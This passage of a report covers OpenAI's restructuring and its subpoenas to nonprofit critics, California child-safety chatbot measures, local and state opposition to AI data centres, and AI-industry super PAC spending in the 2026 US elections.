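| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Say over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | Only through its powers over safety and directors |

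The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board, but when the restructuring closed, every other director sat on both boards. The nonprofit was supposed to supervise the company, so its directors would mostly be supervising themselves. The attorneys general required that within a year the nonprofit have a second director who does not sit on the PBC's board.

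It's hard to say whether the nonprofit got a fair price. OpenAI never published the profit caps, so outsiders can't compare the nonprofit's 26 per cent stake with its former right to all profits above those caps. The nonprofit gets extra shares only if the public benefit corporation's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the campaigners worry that this gives it a reason to prefer speed to caution. They called the outcome a substantial improvement on the proposal but still contrary to the charity's mission. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the arrangement "impermissible".

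### How much the campaign can claim

The campaign deserves only modest credit for the May reversal. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review in October 2024, six months before the open letter. Her office says OpenAI changed its plan "after engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and doesn't mention the campaigners. Jennings may have wanted the credit, but a company is unlikely to redesign its ownership in under three weeks because of a letter, and the talks with the two states had been going on for months.

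Musk's opposition also mattered. He had helped to found OpenAI, left in 2018 and sued it in 2024 for abandoning its mission. In February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which made a $30 billion stake look much too small. The nonprofit's power to appoint directors may not have been much of a concession either. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit board special voting rights to defend against Musk, and such rights protect the existing leadership from any hostile buyer.

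The October safety terms are better evidence of the campaign's influence. Nothing in the original plan gave the nonprofit a say over safety, and no investor had a reason to ask for one. The campaigners had set out their concerns in detail on 12 May, while the terms were still open, and the final agreement dealt with many of them. For example, the PBC had to adopt the OpenAI Charter, in which the organisation promised to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to AGI first and to help it instead. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions". The campaign at least gave the attorneys general a detailed list of concerns and evidence that former insiders shared them, though the attorneys general might have thought of all this themselves.

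### The subpoenas

While the two states were still reviewing the plan, OpenAI's lawyers began demanding documents from its opponents through third-party subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence for a lawsuit between other people. In an American federal case, a lawyer for either side can issue one without asking a judge, and anyone who ignores it risks being held in contempt of court. The recipient can object, or ask a judge to cancel or narrow the request, but needs a lawyer to do either properly. Someone also has to preserve and search years of emails and texts, and check which are confidential. Large companies have a department for this work, but at the Midas Project all of it fell to Johnston.

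At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas in connection with Musk's lawsuit, as NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The recipients came from every part of the campaign. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (The Verge) lists the San Francisco Foundation, a member of EyesOnOpenAI; the two groups whose lawyers had helped write the open letter; FLI; and the campaign group Ekō.

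Encode had three full-time staff. In early August 2025 OpenAI served one subpoena on the organisation and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). In an account reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin says a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating. He kept quiet until Newsom had signed the bill because he didn't want to distract from it.

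Johnston similarly says OpenAI wanted every message and document his group, the Midas Project, had about the restructuring. In Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston says the company also asked about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to. Some weeks later, he reported that insurance brokers had refused to cover the group because of press coverage of the subpoena. Only Johnston has described these refusals, and nothing suggests OpenAI foresaw them. But a watchdog that publicly accuses a very rich company needs insurance against lawsuits, so being unable to get it could limit what the group dares to publish.

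### OpenAI's reasons

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were behind its critics. He pointed out that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit by filing a brief that supported his request to stop the restructuring. He said that using a sheriff's deputy was normal and that OpenAI wasn't suing Encode or Calvin. According to The Decoder, he also claimed that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how it fitted with other rules.

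OpenAI had some grounds for suspicion. Musk, a competitor, was suing it, had tried to buy it, and had given FLI $10 million a decade earlier. If he had secretly paid for a campaign by supposedly independent charities, that would have been astroturfing, and a court might well have wanted to know. OpenAI had much less reason to suspect Johnston. Kwon wrote that the Midas Project had appeared suddenly around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old, had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had said that Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

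Ann O'Leary, a lawyer at OpenAI, gave a broader reason. The Decoder reports that she wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and asked whether their backers owned shares in OpenAI's competitors. That is a fair question to ask in public about any advocacy group, but it is less clear why it belongs in a lawsuit brought by Musk when the backer is someone else.

Some people at OpenAI objected to the subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that they didn't "seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

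After a three-week trial, a jury in Oakland decided on 18 May 2026 that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late, and the judge agreed. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors needed less than two hours and stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The jurors therefore did not decide whether OpenAI broke its charitable promises, and their verdict has no bearing on whether the subpoenas were proper. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

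### Grants and a rival ballot measure

OpenAI was also offering nonprofits money. On 8 September 2025, about a month after Calvin received his subpoena, it described a $50 million fund for charities and community organisations. When the restructuring closed, it also pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical ways of making society more resilient to AI, but gave no timetable. The fund is about 0.04 per cent of the nonprofit's new stake, and the pledge is about 19 per cent. Hedley and his colleagues welcomed the attention to safety but saw a possible conflict of interest, because a foundation tied to OpenAI might avoid research that exposed flaws in OpenAI's models, or pay to teach unemployed people to use ChatGPT.

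OpenAI's partnership with Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, was more surprising. In 2025 Common Sense had sponsored AB 1064, a California bill to keep children away from companion chatbots, which are designed to act like a friend or partner, if they lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. Nine days later, Common Sense filed a ballot initiative, which would let voters pass a law without the governor's approval. OpenAI then filed its own. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, and that under both texts the measure with more votes would prevail. Voters who wanted to protect children could easily have picked the weaker measure.

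On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The act would require chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, give parents more control, stop advertising aimed at children, and prevent chatbots from simulating romance with children or making them emotionally dependent. OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million on it. According to a news report republished by MEXC, the merged text left out Common Sense's proposals to ban phones in schools and give families a right to sue AI companies over harm. The second omission mattered more to OpenAI, which several families were already suing over teenagers' suicides.

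Other child-safety groups criticized the deal. EPIC (2026), which joined a coalition asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, argued that it limited families' ability to sue and let companies write the rules for harm they had caused. According to Wikipedia's article on the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, Common Sense met some of the critics in February, and the partners then put the measure on hold and sought legislation instead.

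That coalition caused a second dispute. The San Francisco Standard found that OpenAI was its only funder, although the coalition's website and emails to potential members did not mention OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" on finding out, and at least two groups left. Lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition, but local television had described the company as joining forces with it.

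The funding was technically public. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form filed with the state in January, gives the committee's name with the words "sponsored by OpenAI" and lists O'Leary, the lawyer who had demanded to know who was funding OpenAI's critics, as the company's contact. But a parent reading the coalition's website would have had no reason to look for that form. The member groups were real and presumably believed in the cause, so this differed from the invented comments on net neutrality. Still, a company was paying for a coalition that looked independent to the people it recruited, which is close enough to astroturfing that disclosing the funding in a state filing doesn't excuse it.

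The legislature then wrote its own bill, SB 1119. On 28 August OpenAI wrote to Newsom (2026) that it strongly supported the bill, and he signed it on 10 September. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children before releasing a product and to have a plan for users who threaten to harm themselves. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* adds that child accounts will stop after an hour of continuous use or two hours in a day, unless a parent changes the setting. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI.

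OpenAI had moved from opposing a bill to supporting one within a year. The reason may be that SB 1119 preserves teenagers' access to AI, which AB 1064 had threatened. OpenAI praised this repeatedly in its letter. The law still includes independent audits and goes well beyond OpenAI's first ballot proposal, so Common Sense and the groups that objected to its deal can both claim some credit for it.

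### Ordinary litigation or an attempt to silence critics

American courts have a test for part of this problem. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a case about California's ban on same-sex marriage, a federal appeals court held that demanding a political campaign's internal messages can discourage people from taking part in politics. Once the campaign shows that risk, the other side must show that the messages are highly relevant to its case, that it can't get the information elsewhere and that it has asked for no more than it needs.

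OpenAI's questions about Musk would probably pass the *Perry* test, because whether he had paid or directed a group was relevant to OpenAI's account of the lawsuit, and the group itself was an obvious source for that information. The demand for Calvin's messages about SB 53 is much harder to defend, because Musk's claims concerned promises made to a charity and the bill concerned safety reports. The demand for Johnston's list of congressional offices is hard to defend for the same reason. However, *Perry* mainly protects a campaign's private discussions of strategy, so messages to legislators or journalists might get less protection.

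Motive isn't part of the test, and outsiders can only infer it. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, since it sent the demands while two attorneys general were weighing the critics' arguments and the legislature was weighing Encode's bill. But Musk's lawsuit had its own schedule, and a company preparing for trial can't always choose when to send demands. The choice of method is more telling, because Johnston says he would gladly have told OpenAI that he had no money from Musk if anyone had asked. OpenAI could easily have emailed him first and still sent a subpoena if it didn't believe his answer.

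On the five-point scale, the narrow questions about Musk count as ordinary litigation and the rest count as obstruction, whether or not OpenAI meant to obstruct. A small group loses the same weeks of work either way, and even a group that would win under *Perry* has to find a lawyer first.

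## Local opposition to data centres

A company needs local permission to build a data centre, though not to train an AI model. The largest centres, known as hyperscale, hold thousands of servers and can cover hundreds of acres. They need an electricity grid connection, often a lot of water for cooling, and land where the local zoning code (the rules on what owners may build where) allows a data centre. In much of the United States, a town council or county board makes the zoning decision. Its members may owe their seats to a few hundred votes, and they meet objectors in their daily lives.

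Opposition has grown quickly. In the first three months of 2026 the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, according to Fortune (2026). A poll that August found that 75 per cent of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, whereas a year earlier they had been about evenly split.

### Peculiar, Missouri

In January 2024 Doug Stark, the mayor of Peculiar, a city of about 6,000 people south of Kansas City, announced plans for a 504-acre "data storage and technology park". The developer, Diode Ventures, wanted to spend $1.5 billion on up to seven buildings beside a new substation, Data Center Dynamics reports. To accommodate the project, the city added a definition of "data center" to its light industrial zoning code.

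The secrecy agreements that Pi and colleagues describe bound residents' elected representatives, which made it hard for residents to learn more. The aldermen, who make up the city's governing board, don't seem to have known much themselves. One of them, Robert Wells, later said city staff had compared the project to computer manufacturing and left out how much water and power it would need.

Opponents of a data centre in Peculiar, Missouri, planted yard signs, helped at a farmers' market booth, signed petitions and prayed together in a field one October night, according to *A Rural Missouri Town Fights Big Tech, and Itself*. Their Facebook group had nearly 1,000 members. Ledonne, in *Peculiar reverses zoning for data center after cries from neighbors*, puts this at a sixth of the town's population, but some opponents lived in neighbouring Raymore, so the share of residents who had joined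 was probably lower.

Peculiar's planning commission held a hearing full of shouting and accusations, then split three to three. A week later, 13 residents spoke against the project before the aldermen, who voted unanimously to remove data centres from the code. Bassett reports in *Peculiar unanimously kills data center* that one alderman apologised to the audience, and to his friends and family for the disruption to their lives. The board then went into closed session to discuss litigation.

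Stark complained that the aldermen had given in to a "boisterous and ill-informed group". If the group was ill-informed, the secrecy agreements were partly to blame. Officials who want a project can also obstruct a campaign as effectively as the developer can. One resident said that the city administrator had complained about her to her employer, a congressman, after she spoke at earlier meetings, and the administrator didn't deny it.

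### Festus and Saline

Festus, another Missouri town, has just under 14,000 people. Hundreds of them came to a council meeting on 30 March 2026 to oppose a $6 billion data centre, and the council approved it anyway. Opponents had complained that officials met the developer, CRG, without the public's knowledge (KRPS, 2026). Voters then removed four of the eight council members, and residents started a petition against the others and the mayor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Small Missouri town ousts half its city council*. The election did not cancel the approval, so residents also sued to undo it.

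A local vote against a project doesn't always stop it. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began within weeks, Fortune (2026) reports. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that some developers have started to respond to opposition with lawsuits and have already won some of them. A small town that refuses a project has to consider the cost of defending that decision in court against a company that can afford years of litigation.

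### Counting the blocked projects

Three organisations publish the most widely quoted counts of local opposition to data centres. One is Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs, which counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. It publishes short summaries, such as *Q1 2026* (2026), and sells the full reports. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter.

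Heatmap Pro, the data service of a climate news site, counts only cancellations. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) summarise its results. The third organisation is Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. Its latest count appears in Johnson (2026), *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, and McLaren (2026), *Data center cancellations double*.

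| Compiler | What it counts | Period | Projects | Planned investment | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | Fortune |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | 2025 | 25 | Not given | Gizmodo |
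| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | July–September 2026 | Not given | $130 billion | Random Lengths News |
| Relae | Stopped by opposition | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Johnson, McLaren |

The counts show that opposition stops far more projects than it did two years ago. Heatmap Pro found only two cancellations in 2023 and six in 2024. But the totals differ widely between sources. For the same three months of 2026, Heatmap Pro's total is twice Relae's. Growth has also been uneven, and Data Center Watch's figures fell by almost half between the first and second quarters.

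The counts differ largely because some include delays. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed $46 billion worth. Early in 2026, Data Center Watch was counting 75 projects in a quarter, while Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) put new cancellations at just over 20. In February, Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) found four cancellations and four more projects that were unlikely to go ahead.

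The dollar figures are what developers said they would spend. Heatmap Pro thinks its total is too low, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose a figure. But developers propose more than they intend to build, sometimes applying in several places for one project, so some of the "lost" investment would never have happened. All three compilers also sell data or advice to businesses worried about local opposition, which gives them a reason to find that the risk is large. The number of outright cancellations is the safest figure, though someone still has to judge whether residents or a shortage of power caused each one.

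### Local and state moratoria

Many governments now adopt a moratorium before a developer applies, to give themselves time to write rules. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several from the summer of 2026. Santa Fe County in New Mexico stopped new construction for 18 months. Independence County in Arkansas did so until 2031, citing its limited water supply, although nobody had proposed a data centre there. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion centre in Hermantown, a neighbouring city in Minnesota.

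Most of these places had few data centres, but Loudoun County in Virginia has the largest cluster in the world. Its board voted in September to pause new applications, according to a Data Center Dynamics headline from that month.

Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. In July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium. According to her office, the state will issue no new environmental permits for hyperscale centres for up to a year, or until it finalises standards on energy, water and air quality, if that is sooner. Applications that were already complete are exempt. AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) notes that the order had little effect on the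 industry because New York hadn't been a destination for the largest centres.

### The pause in Texas

Texas mattered much more because it was the country's fastest-growing data centre market. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had welcomed the industry, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main grid, and barred new connections until the audit was finished. Developers had to disclose their owners, subsidies, and power and water use, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). On 21 September he also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres.

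The grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests for 474 gigawatts of power, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. The most the grid had ever supplied was a little over 90 gigawatts. Much of this demand was never real. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, had said in June that a lot of it wouldn't come. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects requesting a total of 302 gigawatts from its first study of new connections. So reports that Abbott had frozen more than 1,800 projects overstated the size of the pause.

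The pause also had gaps. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) told developers that about 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's area, and that a centre that generated all its own power might not need ERCOT's approval. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider such alternatives. Some environmental permits also went through despite Abbott's order. The regulator suspended them and shut down its automated filing system after the campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

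The regulator resumed issuing permits on 16 November, before ERCOT had published its findings. The first new permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). The pause on grid connections seems to have continued. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that anyone had lifted it. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes stricter laws.

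### Bills, water, noise and tax breaks

The complaint about electricity bills is strong where a utility can add the cost of serving a new data centre to everyone's rates. Households may then pay for substations, power lines and generators they didn't need. Technology companies haven't always offered to pay these costs. Press Herald describes their dispute with an Ohio utility that wanted them to contribute more towards transmission upgrades.

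Regulators can fix much of this. A Texas law from 2025 makes large users cover most of the grid upgrades they need. Heavy demand can still raise the price of power itself, and Fortune cites a projected rise of 6 to 29 per cent in wholesale costs. That range is too wide to predict what a family will pay, and wholesale power is only part of a household bill.

Water use varies widely between sites because it depends on how a centre cools its servers. Evaporative cooling consumes water, while a closed-loop system recirculates it. Complaints about water use are therefore convincing in a dry county where the centre uses evaporative cooling, and weak in a wet one where it uses a closed loop. Residents often can't tell which system a centre will use, and even the state of Texas had to order developers to disclose their water figures.

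Noise from fans and backup generators affects only people nearby, but it can be serious for them. Officials can address it by requiring more distance between a centre and the nearest homes. There is less evidence on property values. A resident who lived across the road from the Peculiar site said no buyer would consider her house while the project was pending. Her example shows how a proposed data centre can affect one sale, but it provides little evidence about prices once a centre is running.

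The argument over tax breaks is about what a town gets in return. In Abilene, Texas, Oracle's representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs at a campus with eight buildings, but the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run it at about 100. Oracle says the city should still receive about $30 million a year after its tax abatement. Kern also reports that sales tax revenue was running 34 per cent above the previous year's and that rents had risen by nearly 50 per cent. Some of the extra sales tax probably came from spending by construction workers and will disappear when they leave. On this evidence, data centres create few permanent jobs for their size, as critics say, but they do bring towns some revenue.

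### What the developers offered

Secrecy has hurt the industry more than any of its other practices. Developers say they need it because competitors want the same sites, and landowners will ask for more money if they know a very rich company is buying. But it also keeps residents from preparing until a vote is close. St. Louis Public Radio (2025) spoke to Tim Kline, a farmer next to a proposed site in St. Charles, Missouri, who had heard that many of his elected officials had signed non-disclosure agreements. He asked how they could work for the city's citizens if they couldn't discuss the project before voting on it. Some states have restricted these agreements, and legislators in Texas have proposed making all deals between data centres and cities public, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

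Developers have also promised money. In Peculiar, Diode advertised new revenue for the city and its schools. Carbon Direct found that developers mostly negotiated community benefits late and responded to opposition after it had formed. By then, residents may see a park or a childcare fund as a bribe.

Being open about plans for a data centre doesn't always reduce opposition. St. Louis Magazine's *Pacific residents push back on $16B data center* reports that Beltline Energy showed residents of Pacific, Missouri, its plans for a $16 billion centre before the formal review, and they still turned out in large numbers to oppose it. Some people don't want a 500-acre data centre nearby, however well the developer explains it.

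Microsoft made one of the broadest pledges in January 2026, when it said it would pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, replace more water than it used, and stop asking towns for property tax reductions. The tax promise is easy to check because a council would have to approve any reduction, but the electricity promise is much harder to check because contracts between utilities and their largest customers are often confidential. Microsoft also left open who decides what it costs to serve its data centres.

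A developer's promises protect residents better in a contract than in a press release. The City of St. Louis approved a data centre permit with a community benefits agreement that sets a construction schedule and requires the developer to name its tenants unless national security prevents this. The developer must also file a plan for removing the equipment if the building stands empty for more than a year. The city can seek compensation if the developer breaks certain terms, so residents don't have to rely on the company's goodwill.

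Many companies are also building their own power plants. S&P Global reports that developers in North America have begun early construction of about 55 gigawatts of generating capacity next to the sites that will use it. They are doing this mainly because a grid connection takes five to seven years in some areas, but it also helps them avoid a pause like the one in Texas. A private plant addresses the complaint about household bills, but it may burn gas near residents who had previously objected only to noise.

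### Slowing AI or moving it

Cancelling a project slows AI only if developers are short of places to build. If they are short of electricity or transformers, the equipment for the cancelled site can go to another one. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports an estimate that up to half of the data centre projects due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late. It lists power limits, equipment shortages and local opposition among the causes. When power and equipment are scarce, a town that refuses a data centre mostly changes which town gets it. Superior's moratorium, for example, did not stop Google from building next door.

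Until recently, the cancelled capacity was small compared with expected demand. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have used 4.7 gigawatts, while forecasters expect American data centres to need 106 gigawatts by 2035. The largest technology companies still planned to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. But Heatmap Pro found that about half of the projects that met local opposition that year were cancelled, and that opponents were fighting other projects worth roughly $1 trillion. If places like Loudoun County and Texas keep their pauses, good sites could become scarce enough to delay the whole industry. For now, the campaigns seem to raise costs and shift construction elsewhere more than they slow AI.

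This makes data centres an awkward cause for groups that fear human extinction from AI. Local opponents have hundreds of groups, voters whom politicians fear and permits that can be refused, all of which PauseAI lacks. Denver7 reports that an organiser at the October walkout in Denver raised both causes, asking for a freeze on AI and a statewide moratorium, along with "real guardrails" for data centres.

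A developer can satisfy many local opponents by paying for its own power, recycling its water and building further from houses, but the centre will still train the same models. Chad Buck, who helped lead the opposition in Peculiar, said his neighbours were "probably not even against data centers, if they're done correctly". Someone who wants to halt the training of more powerful AI could work with him to stop a badly planned project, but they would probably disagree about a well-planned one. A campaign could also make a future pause in training harder to enforce if it drove developers to countries that share less information about what they build.

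## Election spending by AI companies and their critics in 2026

Two networks of political groups fought over AI policy in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules that would override state AI laws. Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, wanted stricter rules and opposed attempts to override state laws. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found that many of the ads never mentioned AI. Leading the Future paid for ads that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

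### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that in the 2024 elections Fairshake raised a very large fund, punished candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked, and gave money to allies and possible allies in both parties. Protos' *How much Fairshake and its affiliates spent in your state* reports that more than $40 million went to Ohio, where the Republican Bernie Moreno defeated Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic. Fairshake also spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Democratic Senate primary, and about as much supporting each of two Democrats who won Senate seats.

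The fund also deters politicians it never attacks. A member of Congress with no strong views on crypto gains little by supporting strict rules and may face $10 million of hostile advertising as a result. The ads don't need to discuss crypto, because only other politicians have to understand why the fund is running them. Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins (crypto tokens tied to the value of ordinary money), according to a CNBC report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

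AI is harder to defend this way. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) pointed out that only a small minority of Americans own crypto, whereas anger about AI was growing in both parties. A candidate attacked by an unpopular industry can use the attack in their own advertising. Even Fairshake's victory in Ohio didn't last. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026 after drawing on voters' unease about data centres.

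### The two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 under Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Fairshake spokesman (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). It passes most of its money to two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, promotes the industry without naming its donors.

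The network claimed to have raised $125 million. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) reaches the same total by adding $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million from each of its two founders, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. But the main committee had received only $75.98 million by 14 October 2026, according to the filings in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. That is close to the $75 million that the founders and the Brockmans gave, so the firm's $50 million is probably the founders' money counted twice.

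Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First. Its core organization, the 501(c)(4) Public First Action, funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats; Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans; and Public First PAC, which backs both. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First PAC, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

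Two smaller efforts joined them. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta set up the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state AI rules, and a separate committee for California. In June 2026, two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance to oppose Leading the Future. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) lists union members, AI safety researchers and current and former OpenAI employees among its backers. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance had less than $400,000 in July.

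Both networks backed Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida. Public First's ads praised his apparent opposition to federal preemption, while Leading the Future, which wanted preemption, spent more than $2 million supporting him. He later came out in favour of state AI rules.

### The contest over Alex Bores

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. The network had spent $2.4 million against him by early May and more than $8.1 million by the vote in June. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's analysis of the filings puts the two sides' total at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of those figures. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

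Whether the spending caused Bores's defeat depends on which alternative it is compared with. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, according to whom Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks, and they "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes" of winning. Encode campaigns for AI safety laws, so Calvin had reason to play down the industry's victory, but Weigel had also written in November that Bores was not close to being the frontrunner. If both networks had stayed out, Bores would probably have lost by more. If Leading the Future had attacked him early and then stopped, leaving him with the publicity and Public First's $15 million, he might have won, since the race was close enough that the last few million dollars of hostile ads could have decided it.

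The result changed little for AI policy. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat one supporter of AI regulation, but the seat went to another, Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres. The group also aimed to frighten politicians elsewhere, an effect that cannot be measured because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to introduce. The attack also helped its opponents raise money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that a quarter of that total came in the ten days up to 30 June.

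### How much each side spent

Public First outspent Leading the Future, based on press totals. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

Federal filings suggest that Leading the Future outspent Public First. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, summarising TechCrunch, puts Leading the Future's share at $27.4 million, which means Public First spent about $23 million. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Public First had spent $1.1 million by 26 October. On these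 figures, Leading the Future spent about $37 million for and against candidates across both stages, and Public First spent about $24 million.

| Network | What the figure covers | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Main committee's income to 14 October | $76 million | Libnanews |
| Leading the Future | Main committee's gifts to other committees | $47 million | Libnanews |
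| Leading the Future | Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | NDTV Profit |
| Public First | Raised by 30 June | More than $80 million | Axios |
| Public First | Gifts from the nonprofit to its super PACs | $24 million | Koltai |
| Public First | Spent on the midterms, by its own count | More than $63 million | NDTV Profit |
| All AI super PACs | Spent on House and Senate races | $79 million | Stan |

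Public First's $63 million must therefore include substantial spending beyond reported candidate advertising, perhaps on issue ads, state races or the last week of the campaign. Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million by mid-October, but most of that was contributions to other committees. Adding those contributions to the cost of the ads they funded would count the same money twice.

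Press reports also differ on how much Leading the Future spent supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, its largest effort of the general election. NDTV Profit gives $4.1 million and Stan $4.8 million, while Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives just over $2 million. The smallest figure covers only American Mission. The largest adds Building the Future, a new super PAC linked to the network, so it's probably the best measure of the network's total spending on the race. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

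### Why the win rates can't be compared

Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, or 59 per cent. Leading the Future won 41 of 48, or 85 per cent, with two races still uncalled when Bloomberg counted. A group's expected number of wins $W$ is

$$E[W] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i + e_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that candidate $i$ would have won without the group's help and $e_i$ is the change that the help makes. Only $e_i$ measures influence, but a group can raise its win rate simply by choosing candidates with a high $p_i$. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 25 per cent chance. It should expect 41 wins even if its money has no effect at all.

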